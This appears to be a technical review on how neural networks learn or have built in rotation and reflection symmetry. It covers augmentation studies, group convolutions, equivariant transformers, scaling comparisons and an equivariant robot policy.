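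The usual augmentations add little symmetry for photographs. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on ImageNet with and without random crops and mirroring. They measured invariance by how much closer a photograph's features were to those of its own transformed copy than to those of a different transformed photograph. The augmentations slightly increased invariance to shifts, barely changed invariance to scale, and had mixed effects on invariance to other transformations.

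They improved accuracy much more. The same ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 63.5% without augmentation, 69.1% with random shifts of up to 30% of the image's width and height, and 70.1% with the standard random crops. Shifts help partly because the network's downsampling layers break the shift symmetry that CNNs are supposed to have. Shifts also push part of the picture out of view, so the network learns to recognize objects from incomplete images.

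### Variation in the photographs themselves

Bouchacourt and colleagues found that training had a larger effect on invariance than either augmentation or architecture. Even without augmentation, the trained ResNet and transformer were both more invariant to shifts and to changes in color and brightness than untrained ones. The transformer was slightly more invariant to shifts than the ResNet, both before and after training. An untrained ResNet is equivariant to shifts by design, which means its features move with the image and so are not invariant.

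Training made the networks less invariant to rotation and shearing. The score compares each change with the typical distance between different photographs, so the nearly constant features of untrained networks don't alone explain this result. The result is consistent with the survey, which compared trained networks with one another and used only tiny rotations.

Bouchacourt and colleagues propose that training increases some invariances and reduces others because networks learn to ignore the ways in which photographs of the same class differ. To find these differences, they took pairs of photographs from the same class and checked which transformations of the second brought its features closer to those of the first. No single transformation helped for every class. Of the best transformations, 78% changed appearance, such as color, rather than geometry. Rotation ranked first for textiles such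 as velvet and wool, which have no natural upright position. Across ImageNet, the invariances that grew during training were mostly to transformations that ranked among the top five for some class.

This explanation is sensible and fits the mirrored pairs and scarce upside-down animals in InceptionV1. But the evidence for it is partly circular, because the ranking uses the features of a trained ResNet-18 rather than an independent description of the photographs. Trained and untrained networks also differ in everything that training involves, including the labels. To isolate the effect of the photographs, one could train the same network on two collections that differ only in how often objects appear tilted.

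### The task

Bruintjes and colleagues made a comparison of nearly this kind with handwritten digits. They used six digits that don't resemble their own rotated versions and trained a seven-layer CNN on three versions of the data:

| Images | What the network had to name | Number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Upright digits | The digit | 6 |
| Each digit rotated by a random number of quarter turns | The digit | 6 |
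| The same rotated digits | The digit and its rotation | 24 |

The second task requires an invariant output, and the third requires the network to track orientation. Yet the rotation scores of the early and middle layers were about the same for all three tasks. The scores differed only late in the network, where they were higher for both rotated tasks after the final pooling step.

So adding rotation to the task did not make the early layers more equivariant to rotation. Perhaps this was unnecessary, since even upright digits contain strokes in many directions. In all three versions, these layers were much more equivariant than invariant, which again suggests rotated copies. But the network had only 20 channels per layer, and its early layers might respond differently on photographs. A direct penalty can affect early layers, as Bökman and Kahl's invariance loss did for mirroring.

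Training a network on two tasks at once can also increase symmetry. Lin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 encoder to classify photographs, to label their pixels, or to do both. The network trained on both tasks had the highest scores for equivariance (about 0.54) and invariance (about 0.22) at the end of the encoder, and the network trained only to classify had the lowest of both. One might have expected the combined network to score between the other two, because classification favors features that ignore an object's position, while labeling pixels requires the position. The combined network's advantage shrank when classification was given less weight in its training.

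Lin and colleagues attribute the classifier's low scores to pooling, because a network that averages over all positions is not penalized for putting a feature in the wrong place. The combined network may also benefit from having more information about each photograph. Training on two tasks that both ignore position would help separate these explanations.

The decoder's design affects how much equivariance is preserved. In a plain decoder, equivariance declined from layer to layer. In a U-Net, whose skip connections pass detailed early features directly to later layers, it fell at first and then recovered.

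### Width and size

To test the effect of width, Bruintjes and colleagues trained a 40-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with one, two, four and eight times the basic number of channels. The wider versions had less translation equivariance in their hidden layers, but about the same invariance at the end of the network. Extra channels produce more chance matches, which would raise the score, so the measure does not explain the drop in equivariance. They suggest that a small network has to use its channels efficiently, and that features which respond consistently to shifts help it do so.

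This is compatible with the survey's finding that larger models have lower errors at the output. A wide network can have many channels that respond to an object's exact position, as long as later layers average them away. The two studies also varied model size differently. EfficientNets, for example, grow in depth, width and image resolution together, while this experiment changed only the width. The experiment also used much larger shifts than the survey, up to half the width of a CIFAR-10 image.

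The claim that small networks generally learn more symmetry is still doubtful. Alsallakh and colleagues found that a network's average filters became less symmetric when they shrank the network drastically. A network may need enough channels to hold the copies of a feature, and extra width might reduce the pressure to share only beyond that point.

### Unfamiliar images

A learned symmetry may not extend to images unlike those in the training set. In their survey, Gruver and colleagues found that classifiers had a larger equivariance error on ImageNet's test images than on its training images, and an even larger error on microscope images of tissue and photographs of the retina. The gap was about the same for CNNs and transformers. Differences in confidence could again explain part of the gap, since networks are usually most confident on the images they trained on.

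Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, examined this with small fully connected networks and handwritten digits in four orientations. All their networks trained on rotated digits. One also had tied weights in its first layer, which made it exactly invariant, and another had a penalty on changes in its output scores:

| Network | Accuracy | Squared change in output scores | Similarity of the pixels it relied on |
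|---|---|---|---|
| Tied weights | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation only | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The first two networks classified almost equally well, but in different ways. The last column compares which parts of a digit most influenced the decision before and after a rotation. With augmentation alone, these parts were quite different at each orientation. The network had apparently learned separate features for the four orientations and linked them all to the same class.

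To see what happens on other images, Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing. Even a little clothing made the class probabilities of the network with augmentation alone less invariant, while the other two networks kept a low error throughout. The first network's separate features evidently agreed with one another only on images close to the training digits.

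The penalty lowered accuracy by about six percentage points, and Moskalev and colleagues looked for the reason in a network with a single layer of weights. Let d be the difference between an image and its rotated copy. The penalty pushes the network's response to d toward zero and leaves its response to patterns perpendicular to d unchanged. The penalty therefore never increases the network's greatest sensitivity to changes in the input, but it doesn't necessarily make the network less sensitive to every change. In their trained networks, though, the greatest sensitivity fell considerably. These networks seem to have become invariant to rotation partly by responding less to any change, including changes that distinguish one digit from another.

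### Averaging many networks

Averaging separately trained networks can make a learned symmetry hold on any image. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved that the average of infinitely many infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant if the networks train on every transformed version of each image in the training set. This holds throughout training and for every input, even random noise.

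The reason resembles Bökman and Kahl's argument about mirrored twins. Here, a fully connected network's twin starts with the same random weights, except that each first-layer filter is rotated by a quarter turn. If the training set contains all four rotations of each image, rotating the whole set only reorders its images, so the two networks remain twins throughout training. The twin therefore gives the same output for an image rotated by a quarter turn as the original network gives for the unrotated image. Random initialization is equally likely to produce either network, so the average output over all starting weights is the same for both images.

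*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves a version of this result for networks of ordinary width that train on randomly transformed images. The proof requires the distribution of initial weights to have the symmetry and the architecture to be compatible with it. For example, a CNN with asymmetrically shaped filters would fail the second condition, because the transformed filters would not fit the same architecture.

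The individual networks don't have to be equivariant, and in practice they are not. Gerken and Kessel trained fully connected networks to predict the energy of a small grid of magnets, which stays the same when the grid rotates. On inputs unlike the training data, a single network's predictions typically varied over the four rotations by 82% of a normal energy value. The average prediction of many wide networks varied by 0.8%.

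They also trained CNNs on rotated pictures of clothing and tested them on handwritten digits. The next table shows how many rotated versions of a digit received the same class as the unrotated one, counting that one too:

| Rotations in the group | Single network | Average of 100 networks | Built-in equivariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.41 | 3.85 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 6.73 | 7.72 | 7.71 |
| 16 | 12.77 | 15.24 | 15.08 |

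The equivariant network was not perfectly consistent for 8 and 16 rotations because those angles require interpolation. The ensemble did about as well but needed 100 networks. If consistency is the only aim, running one network on all 16 rotated copies of an image and averaging the outputs takes less compute and gives the same guarantee, apart from interpolation errors. An ensemble makes more sense when it is also needed for another purpose, such as estimating how uncertain a prediction is.

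### When one class lacks some poses

These theorems assume that the training data contain all rotations of every image, but real data are less complete. A child may handle a toy in every position but see a wardrobe only upright, and still recognize the wardrobe lying on its side. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested whether standard networks can likewise extend a symmetry from some objects to others.

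One study trained a fully connected network, a CNN and a small vision transformer on handwritten digits rotated to eight angles, but left out upright images of one digit. All three networks did well on new images of the digand angle combinations they had trained on, but much worse on the missing upright digit. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help, but using more angles improved the results for all three.

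Perin and Deny explain this with a theory of very wide networks, which predict the label of a new image from its similarity to the training images. The architecture fixes how the network measures similarity. Suppose there are two classes, labeled +1 and −1, and we arrange all their rotated images in a ring so that the classes alternate. Suppose also that the similarity K of two images depends only on how far apart they are in the ring. If we withhold one image, the error in its predicted label is

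error = (1/λ_alt) / average of (1/λ)

The λ values are the eigenvalues of K, which give the strength of each harmonic around the ring. λ_alt is the eigenvalue for the harmonic that alternates between +1 and −1, as the labels do. An error above 1 means the withheld image is misclassified.

The formula follows from a standard result for this kind of prediction: the error at a withheld image is the image's entry in K⁻¹y divided by its diagonal entry in K⁻¹, where y is the list of labels. Since y is the alternating harmonic, K⁻¹ only multiplies it by 1/λ_alt. The diagonal entries of K⁻¹ all equal the average of 1/λ.

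For example, take two classes with two poses each. Let a be the similarity between images of different classes and b the similarity between the two poses of one class, with each image having similarity 1 to itself. The eigenvalues are 1 + 2a + b, 1 − b (twice) and 1 − 2a + b, and the last of these is λ_alt. For a withheld image with the label +1, this gives:

| a (other class) | b (other pose) | Error | Predicted label |
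|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.01 | −1.01 |

The network classifies the missing pose correctly in the first row, where it looks more like the other pose of its own class, and incorrectly in the second, where it looks more like the other class. That other class appears in every pose, but the network never uses it to learn what rotation does. It succeeds only if the classes are far enough apart or the known poses are close enough to the missing one, which is why more angles helped.

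Real digits don't form such a regular ring, so Perin and Deny average the similarities to make the formula apply. Its predictions still tracked the errors of wide fully connected networks on pairs of digits, and agreed qualitatively with trained networks of ordinary width. A more serious limit is that the theory's measure of similarity never changes, whereas real networks learn new features as they train. A network pretrained on millions of photographs might learn features that carry over between classes. But in a 2025 study by Ollikka and colleagues, which Perin and Deny cite, people recognized objects in unusual poses better than leading vision networks and most vision-language models did, so pretraining had not solved the problem for most models of that time.

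### Rotation in DINOv3 and other large models

Most of the networks discussed so far are from 2023 or earlier, or use architectures from that period. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (Mason, Gjølbye et al., 2025) tested newer ones, including DINOv3, a large transformer from 2025 trained on about 1.7 billion unlabeled images. The paper compared DINOv3 with its predecessor DINOv2, with CLIP, which learned by matching images to captions, and with a transformer trained on class labels.

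Each test pair showed either one object from two angles or an object and its mirror image from two angles. The objects were pieces of text, arrangements of fruit and figures made of blocks. For every layer of each model, Mason and colleagues trained a small classifier to distinguish the two cases using only that layer's features. They used 20,000 pairs per task.

The three models trained without class labels generally did better than the one trained with them. Accuracy usually peaked in the middle layers and declined toward the end, and larger rotations were harder. For block figures seen from unrestricted angles, only the largest DINOv3 had any success, and only around its 18th layer. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in missing parts of images, failed at every layer. Such models can still learn about rotation. Gruver and colleagues trained one further on rotated digits and found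 it competitive with several specially designed networks.

A model could solve the task with features that ignored an object's pose entirely, provided that they differed between the object and its mirror image. Mason and colleagues nevertheless interpret success as a sign of equivariance, because they think a model must preserve pose to solve the task. Their better evidence is a plot of the features for one block figure as it turned through 360 degrees. In layer 16 of the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3, the features traced a smooth loop in the order of the angles, while in layer 3 they did not. This shows that the later layer represented the angle of that figure in an orderly way, but not that one rule describes the rotation of every object, which equivariance requires.

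Training on randomly mirrored images may contribute to the decline in the last layers. The DINO models and the label-trained transformer were all trained this way, which encourages them to treat an object and its mirror image alike, while the task is to tell them apart. CLIP's training mostly used random crops instead, and it kept the information about text up to its final layers. However, DINOv3 also kept this information despite being trained on mirrored images, so mirroring can't be the whole explanation.

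## What built-in equivariance guarantees, and whether it is worth its cost

Standard networks learn only part of a symmetry, and what they learn may not extend to unfamiliar images. Tying the weights guarantees equivariance for every input, even before training, but only for the transformations the designer chose. It also often makes the network slower.

### A group convolution for quarter turns

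Cohen and Welling's group convolution extends ordinary convolution from shifts to rotations. Its first layer applies each learned filter four times, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Fu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer*, use the same step to turn image patches into tokens. In simplified form, it is

z_g = (gψ) ∗ x for every turn g

where x is the image, ψ is the learned filter, gψ is the turned filter and ∗ means filtering. One learned filter therefore produces four orientation channels. If it is the 0-degree edge filter from the first example, the channels are the four edge channels, and a quarter turn of the image moves each map and passes it to the next channel.

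Each filter in the second layer has four grids of weights for every first-layer filter, one per orientation channel. To make the 90-degree copy of a second-layer filter, the layer turns each grid by 90 degrees and moves it to the next orientation channel.

A corner detector shows why both steps are necessary. On the left side of a bright square, brightness rises toward the right (a 0-degree edge), and on the bottom side it rises upward (a 90-degree edge). A detector for the bottom-left corner can therefore respond to a 0-degree edge above a point and a 90-degree edge to the right of it. A counterclockwise quarter turn moves this corner to the bottom right. Turning the grids changes "above" to "left" and "right" to "above", while moving the grids to the next channels changes 0 degrees to 90 and 90 degrees to 180. The copy now responds to a 90-degree edge on the left and a 180-degree edge above,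 which matches the bottom-right corner. Without the change of channels, it would respond to a 0-degree edge on the left and a 90-degree edge above, which matches no corner of the square.

If each grid has a single weight, turning it does nothing and only the change of channels remains. Suppose the weights are 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the inputs are the edge responses from the first example:

| Copy of the filter | Weights for the four channels | Output for 5, 2, 0, 0 | Output after a quarter turn (0, 5, 2, 0) |
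|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 12 | 5 |
| 90° | −1, 2, 1, 0 | −1 | 12 |
| 180° | 0, −1, 2, 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 270° | 1, 0, −1, 2 | 5 | −2 |

The outputs move to the next channel, as the inputs did. A ReLU applies the same function to every channel, so it preserves this pattern, and further layers can repeat the construction. Averaging over positions and orientation channels at the end gives an invariant output. The tied weights exactly satisfy the rotation version of the kernel constraint, which InceptionV1's curve circuits satisfy only approximately.

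### Counting weights and multiplications

Consider a layer with 3 by 3 filters and 64 input and output channels. A group convolution for quarter turns can keep the number of channels the same, which leaves room for 16 different filters in four orientations. Or it can keep 64 different filters, which requires 256 channels:

| Layer | Channels | Learned weights | Multiplications per position |
|---|---|---|---|
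| Ordinary | 64 | 36,864 | 36,864 |
| Group, same number of channels | 64 | 9,216 | 36,864 |
| Group, same number of different filters | 256 | 147,456 | 589,824 |

If an equivariant layer has as many channels as a standard layer, weight tying reduces the number of weights to a quarter but saves no multiplications. If it instead has as many independently learned filters as the standard layer, it needs 16 times as many multiplications and four times as much memory for its feature maps.

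Rewriting the orientation channels as harmonics can also save multiplications, because each output harmonic depends only on the input harmonic of the same frequency. In the example above, the inputs add up to 7 and the weights to 2, so the outputs must add up to 14, whatever the other harmonics are.

Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025), in *Quick ViTs*, apply this to vision transformers and the eight rotations and reflections of a square. An ordinary linear layer from C channels to C channels needs C² multiplications per token. Theirs splits into four blocks of size C/8 by C/8 and one block of size C/4 by C/4, which it applies twice:

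4(C/8)² + 2(C/4)² = 3C²/16

This is 5.33 times fewer multiplications. The layer has eight times fewer weights, because it stores the larger block only once.

### Steerable networks and equivariant transformers

Group convolution is a special case of a steerable network. In a steerable network, the designer chooses how each set of features responds when the image rotates. Some features may stay the same (the trivial representation). Others may change places, as the orientation channels do in group convolution (the regular representation). A pair of features may also rotate as a 2D vector, by the same angle as the image or a multiple of it (an irreducible representation). Harmonic networks use such pairs, so they can cover all angles rather than only a fixed set.

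A ReLU would break the symmetry of a rotating pair. One solution is to apply the activation function to the pair's length, which rotation doesn't change. Nordström and colleagues instead convert their harmonics back to orientation channels, apply GELU there, and convert the result to harmonics again.

Attention needs little modification. If a rotation multiplies two tokens' features by the same orthogonal matrix, their inner product stays the same, and so does the attention between them. Position vectors are harder to handle because they normally differ at every patch. Fu and colleagues assign the same vector to all patches that quarter turns map onto one another, such as the four corners. *REViT-v2* (Zaheer, Moon and Park, 2026) leaves out position vectors and relies on convolutions to provide spatial information.

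### Where the guarantee leaks

The proofs of equivariance assume that a transformation maps the network's grid onto itself. Edixhoven and colleagues showed that a layer which skips positions can violate this assumption if the image has the wrong width. REViT-v2 also requires the width of the feature map to be divisible by 7, because it computes attention within windows of 7 by 7 positions and a quarter turn otherwise doesn't map windows onto windows.

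These two conditions can conflict. Suppose a layer halves the resolution with three-pixel filters and one pixel of padding on each side. Edixhoven and colleagues' rule requires an odd input width i, which gives an output width of (i + 1)/2. These two widths cannot both be divisible by 7, so the windows cannot fit at both resolutions. Filters two pixels wide avoid the problem because they work with even widths such as 224, 112 and 56.

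Zaheer and colleagues measured the equivariance error of REViT-v2 with random weights on 1,024 ImageNet photographs. Training could not have contributed to the result, so any error comes from the design or from the test itself. The figures are average absolute differences between features:

| Built-in symmetries | After the first layers | Before the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter turns | 0.00014 | 0.00218 |
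| Quarter turns and reflections | 0.00132 | 0.00008 |
| Rotations in steps of 45° | 0.00147 | 0.00010 |

They attribute the errors in the last row to interpolation. Interpolation can't explain the errors in the first two rows, because quarter turns and reflections only rearrange pixels. Those errors might come from rounding in low-precision arithmetic or from subsampling that starts from one side of the image. Repeating the test at higher numerical precision would help tell which.

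The size of these errors is also hard to judge, because Zaheer and colleagues did not divide them by the size of the features. The 45° network has a smaller final error than the quarter-turn network, even though it is the only one that needs interpolation. This may simply be because the 45° network's final features are smaller.

Rotations that don't fit the patch grid also make equivariance inexact. *EquiVLA* (2026) describes a robot policy that rotates images in steps of 45 degrees and assigns each rotated patch to the nearest place on the grid. Because of this rounding, two rotations in succession may not have the same effect as the single combined rotation. On a grid of 14 by 14 patches, up to 68 of the 196 patches end up in different places, though none do for combinations of quarter turns.

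Aliasing can break equivariance even if the weights are perfectly tied. Gruver and colleagues conclude that activation functions contribute substantially to equivariance error, even in networks designed for equivariance. A guarantee of equivariance to 90-degree rotations also doesn't cover a 30-degree rotation.

### The case for learning the symmetry

Gruver and colleagues tested the value of built-in equivariance on a task where rotation symmetry clearly matters, the recognition of handwritten digits turned to any angle. They took a vision transformer that had learned to fill in missing parts of images and trained it on rotated digits for another 100 passes through the data. They then compared it with published results for networks with built-in rotation symmetry:

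| Network | Test error |
|---|---|
| G-CNN (group convolution) | 2.28% |
| H-Net (harmonic network) | 1.69% |
| ORN | 1.54% |
| TI-Pooling | 1.2% |
| **Fine-tuned transformer** | **1.14%** |
| RotEqNet | 1.09% |
| E(2)-CNN (steerable network) | 0.68% |

The transformer has no rotation symmetry built into its architecture, but it beat four of the six specialized designs. The best specialized design still made 40% fewer errors than the transformer. The comparison also mixes the effects of architecture and pretraining, because the transformer was first trained on many other images. It measures accuracy, which is only indirect evidence of invariance.

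This comparison dates from 2022, but newer equivariant transformers don't necessarily do better on these digits. In 2026, Zaheer and colleagues reported 98.26% accuracy (1.74% error) for a version of REViT-v2. But that model had only about 103,000 parameters, and they aimed to make attention more efficient rather than set a record.

Protein structure prediction is a more prominent example. In 2022, Gruver and colleagues cited AlphaFold as a success for built-in equivariance, but the architecture of AlphaFold 3, from 2024, is not equivariant. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of AlphaFold 3 and of a model that predicts the shapes of molecules found no benefit from equivariant architectures and used data augmentation instead.

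Speed is a good reason to choose an ordinary network. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (Shen, Nowara and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks with built-in three-dimensional rotation symmetry can be 10 to 100 times slower than ordinary ones, although part of the difference comes from less optimized software. They can also be harder to train. With the time saved, an ordinary network could be made larger or trained on more data, and so reach a lower error even if its symmetry is imperfect.

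This argument doesn't apply to every symmetry. Attention layers already have built-in symmetry under reordering of the tokens, and almost no one replaces it with data augmentation. Shen and colleagues point out that this symmetry requires nothing extra, because the designer only has to leave out the position vectors. In their view, building in a symmetry is worthwhile if it reduces error by more than the network loses through slower or harder training.

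### The case for building it in

Brehmer and colleagues tested whether the benefit of equivariance disappears with more data and computation. They trained transformers to predict how three to ten rigid objects move and collide in a physics simulation. One was an ordinary transformer and the other was a transformer with built-in symmetry under three-dimensional rotations, shifts and reflections. They varied the training compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations and fitted a curve to the lowest achievable error L at each amount of compute C:

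ordinary: L = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: L = 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant transformer had about half the error throughout this range. Taken literally, the curves imply that its advantage shrinks from a factor of 2.3 to 1.8 and would disappear near 10²⁷ operations. But the two exponents are uncertain enough that the gap could also be constant, and 10²⁷ is far beyond the tested range.

With few training examples, the equivariant transformer had a much larger advantage. Training the ordinary transformer on randomly transformed copies of the examples closed this gap if each example was used thousands of times. When there was enough data to use each example only once, this augmentation made no difference and the equivariant transformer still performed better.

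The comparison counts theoretical operations rather than training time, which could differ by up to a factor of ten between two models with the same count. The equivariant transformer used the hardware less efficiently. According to the fitted curve, ten times as much compute would lower the ordinary transformer's error by a factor of 10^0.268, or 1.85, so in the worst case the difference in speed would cancel almost all of the equivariant transformer's advantage. Brehmer and colleagues expect better software to narrow that difference.

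Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a stronger effect and measured it in training time as well as operations. They trained four kinds of network to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms, using up to 34 million examples. The exponent shows how quickly the error falls with compute:

| Network | How it handles geometry | Exponent | Error reduction from ten times the compute |
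|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No rotation constraint | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | More detailed features that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 60% |

If these trends continue, the advantage of the equivariant networks grows with scale. The networks ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in hours on identical processors. Penalizing the ordinary network for asymmetric predictions did not improve its exponent, and each training example then took six times as much computation.

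However, the four networks differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC uses only quantities that stay the same under rotation, yet it scales better than EGNN, perhaps because it uses the angles among four atoms at once. The ranking could therefore partly reflect how much geometric information a network uses. Within eSEN, where fewer other things differ, allowing more detailed rotating features improved the scaling exponent. But both versions were equivariant, so this result is also better evidence about the choice of features than about equivariance itself.

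The two scaling studies disagree about whether the gap grows, but they used different tasks and networks. Brehmer and colleagues compared two closely matched transformers, so their study better isolates the effect of symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found ordinary transformers unstable on their task and instead used a network that passes messages between nearby atoms. I am therefore more confident that an advantage exists than that it grows.

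 Better evidence would come from training matched transformers on both tasks.

### Faster transformers for photographs

For photographs, equivariance no longer has to make a network slower. Nordström and colleagues trained large vision transformers on ImageNet and used equivariant layers in the first half of the network. One version then switched to invariant features, so that its output was invariant to quarter turns and reflections. The other, a hybrid, continued with ordinary layers and gave up the guarantee:

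| ViT-H version | Weights | Operations per image | Images per second | Accuracy | Change on rotated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 632 million | 168 billion | 569 | 84.6% | −12.6 points |
| Invariant | 362 million | 104 billion | 657 | 84.7% | 0.0 |
| Hybrid | 356 million | 102 billion | 660 | 85.0% | −13.4 points |

The invariant version matched the ordinary one with 38% fewer operations, but it was only 15% faster because, at these sizes, the processor spends much of its time moving data instead of multiplying. Replacing all the layers would make this model 1.47 times as fast, and one with the dimensions of a 22-billion-parameter transformer 3.54 times as fast. Nordström and colleagues timed the larger model but did not train it.

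The hybrid does not keep the guarantee, even though half of its layers are equivariant. On rotated images, it loses as much accuracy as the ordinary network. On upright photographs, it does slightly better than the invariant version, probably because knowing which way is up helps to recognize objects. When Nordström and colleagues trained the same designs without labels, the hybrid was slightly better than the ordinary network at classifying the pixels of indoor and outdoor scenes, and the invariant version was slightly worse.

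The savings might come from having fewer weights rather than from the symmetry. To check this, Nordström and colleagues trained a smaller hybrid with the same blocks but an unconstrained first layer, which removed the equivariance guarantee. It reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 83.0% for the equivariant version. This suggests that the symmetry itself helps, although the difference is small.

REViT-v2 is weaker evidence on this question. A version with 18 million weights reached 79.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 72.1% for an ordinary transformer with 22 million weights trained on rotated and mirrored photographs. But REViT-v2 also has convolutions, local windows and several resolutions, all of which could improve accuracy without rotation symmetry.

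### A robot policy with a 27-fold lower error

The robot policy in *EquiVLA* adds equivariance to GR00T N1.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. If the objects on a table rotate, the robot's movements should rotate with them. The first change replaces the part of the model that generates movements with an equivariant version. The second runs the existing vision model on eight rotated copies of the image, undoes each rotation on the features and averages the results:

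| Model | Equivariance error | Success in simulation | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 7.754 | 78.1% | 64 ms |
| With equivariant movements | 0.837 | 91.0% | 147 ms |
| With equivariant vision too | 0.284 | 92.6% | 194 ms |

The equivariance error fell by a factor of 27, but the failure rate fell only by a factor of three, from 21.9% to 7.4%. Most of this improvement came from the first change. The second cut the remaining equivariance error by two thirds but raised the success rate by only 1.6 percentage points, so reducing the error further evidently had diminishing returns here.

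On a real robot, the full model succeeded in 72 of 100 trials and GR00T N1.5 in 54. The improvement was largest for building a toy house, which requires gripping a triangular block at the right angle. The full model succeeded 10 times out of 20 on this task, and GR00T N1.5 succeeded 3 times. For folding shorts, which always lay in nearly the same orientation, both models succeeded 17 times out of 20. The results for individual tasks are uncertain because each had only 20 trials, but this pattern is what one would expect if rotation symmetry caused the improvement.

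Here the gain from built-in symmetry grew with the amount of data, from 1.8 percentage points with a tenth of the demonstrations to 14.5 with all of them. This was unexpected, because built-in symmetry is supposed to help most when data are scarce. Perhaps a tenth of the demonstrations was too little for the equivariant movement generator, which had to learn from scratch because it could not reuse the pretrained weights.

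The guarantee also assumes that rotating the scene rotates the image, which is true only if the camera looks straight down. In one simulated test, the camera was slightly tilted and the training examples contained few rotations. When the objects were turned by 10 degrees, the full model's success rate fell from 98.0% to 54.4%, and GR00T N1.5's fell from 83.4% to 25.0%. Both did badly beyond 15 degrees.

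### What the remaining error costs

Shen and colleagues express the equivariance error as a share of a model's total prediction error, which makes it easier to judge whether removing it is worthwhile. For squared errors, the total splits exactly into two parts:

total error = error of the averaged prediction + equivariance error

The averaged prediction is the orbit average described earlier. In the two-output example, the predictions were (3, 1) and (2, 1), and their average was (2.5, 1). Suppose the correct answer is (2, 2). The squared errors of the two predictions are 2 and 1, which average 1.5, while the squared error of the averaged prediction is 1.25. The difference of 0.25 is the equivariance error, so imperfect symmetry causes 17% of the average squared error of 1.5.

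Shen and colleagues tracked this share in three models of molecules that trained on randomly rotated examples:

| Model | Task | Early minimum | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EScAIP | Predicting forces on atoms | About 0.1% | Up to 0.3%, then below 0.1% |
| Proteína | Generating protein structures from noise | 2% or less | 0.04% to 6%, depending on the amount of noise |
| VoxMol | Removing noise from 3D grids of atomic density | About 2% | 5% to 10% |

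All three reached the minimum within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, and the size of the model or training set made little difference. Shen and colleagues attribute this speed to how the equivariance error changes with the weights. Training is slow when the error curves steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others, and this imbalance was 10 to 1,000 times smaller for the equivariance error than for the rest of the error.

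The paper's headline figure of 2% or less is the minimum, reached early in training. The share can rise afterward because the model keeps improving at the task while its equivariance error levels off. The share is also lowest for EScAIP, whose architecture is nearly equivariant. All its hidden features are invariant by design, and the model would be exactly equivariant if its last layer used the same weights for the x, y and z directions.

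VoxMol is more like an ordinary vision network because it applies convolutions to a grid. Its hidden features showed no clear equivariance. The features of a rotated molecule were about as similar to the rotated features of the original as to those of a different molecule. If the test rotated only the positions of the features, it could have missed a learned symmetry in which rotating the molecule also moves features between channels.

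A share of 5% takes little extra compute to offset. On the curve that Brehmer and colleagues fitted to their ordinary transformer, lowering the error by 5% requires about 21% more compute. The curve's exponent would differ for molecules, but an architecture that is ten times slower is hard to justify by this saving in compute alone. Another option is to average the model's predictions over several rotations, which needs no new training but multiplies the compute for each prediction.

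A small equivariance error doesn't prove that an equivariant architecture would bring little benefit. Imperfect symmetry accounts for little of the error, yet built-in symmetry halved the error in the simulation of rigid bodies. The share of error due to imperfect symmetry measures only how much we would gain by averaging a trained model's predictions. Training an equivariant model restricts the search to fewer functions from the start and may find a better one, so the error that remains after averaging can be lower too. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that averaging an ordinary network's predictions over rotations lowered its error by a constant factor and soon stopped helping, without changing the exponent.

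### From molecules to photographs

The strongest evidence for building in symmetry at scale comes from molecules and simulated objects, where the symmetry is exact. A molecule has the same energy in every orientation, and a computer can rotate its coordinates without interpolation. Photographs differ in both respects:

| Results | Data | Rotation symmetry of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Force-field scaling, error as a share of the total | Molecules | Exact |
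| Transformer scaling | Simulated rigid bodies | Exact if gravity rotates with the scene |
| Fine-tuned transformer | Rotated digits | Nearly exact, since every angle is equally common |
| Robot policy | Camera images of a table | Approximate, and weaker if the camera is tilted |
| Quick ViTs, REViT-v2 | ImageNet photographs | Weak, since most photographs are upright |

The scaling exponents for force fields therefore provide little evidence about ImageNet, where a network can benefit from treating different orientations differently. The remaining equivariance error did little harm in the molecular models, but that result doesn't transfer directly to photographs either. The molecular models trained on all orientations, whereas training on photographs usually includes no large rotations. In the Quick ViTs experiment, the ordinary transformer lost 12.6 percentage points of accuracy when the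 photographs were rotated.

The effect of equivariance on speed also depends on the symmetry. Three-dimensional rotations require complicated operations, but the quarter turns and reflections of a square allow simpler layers that save computation. Speed can therefore be a reason to build equivariance into a large vision transformer, even though it was a reason to leave AlphaFold 3 unconstrained.

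Like molecules, microscope and satellite images often have no natural upright position. Nordström and colleagues found that their invariant transformer outperformed the ordinary one on most measures when classifying white blood cells. A scaling study on such images would show whether the advantage persists with more data. It should include an ordinary network trained on rotated copies of the images with the same computing time.
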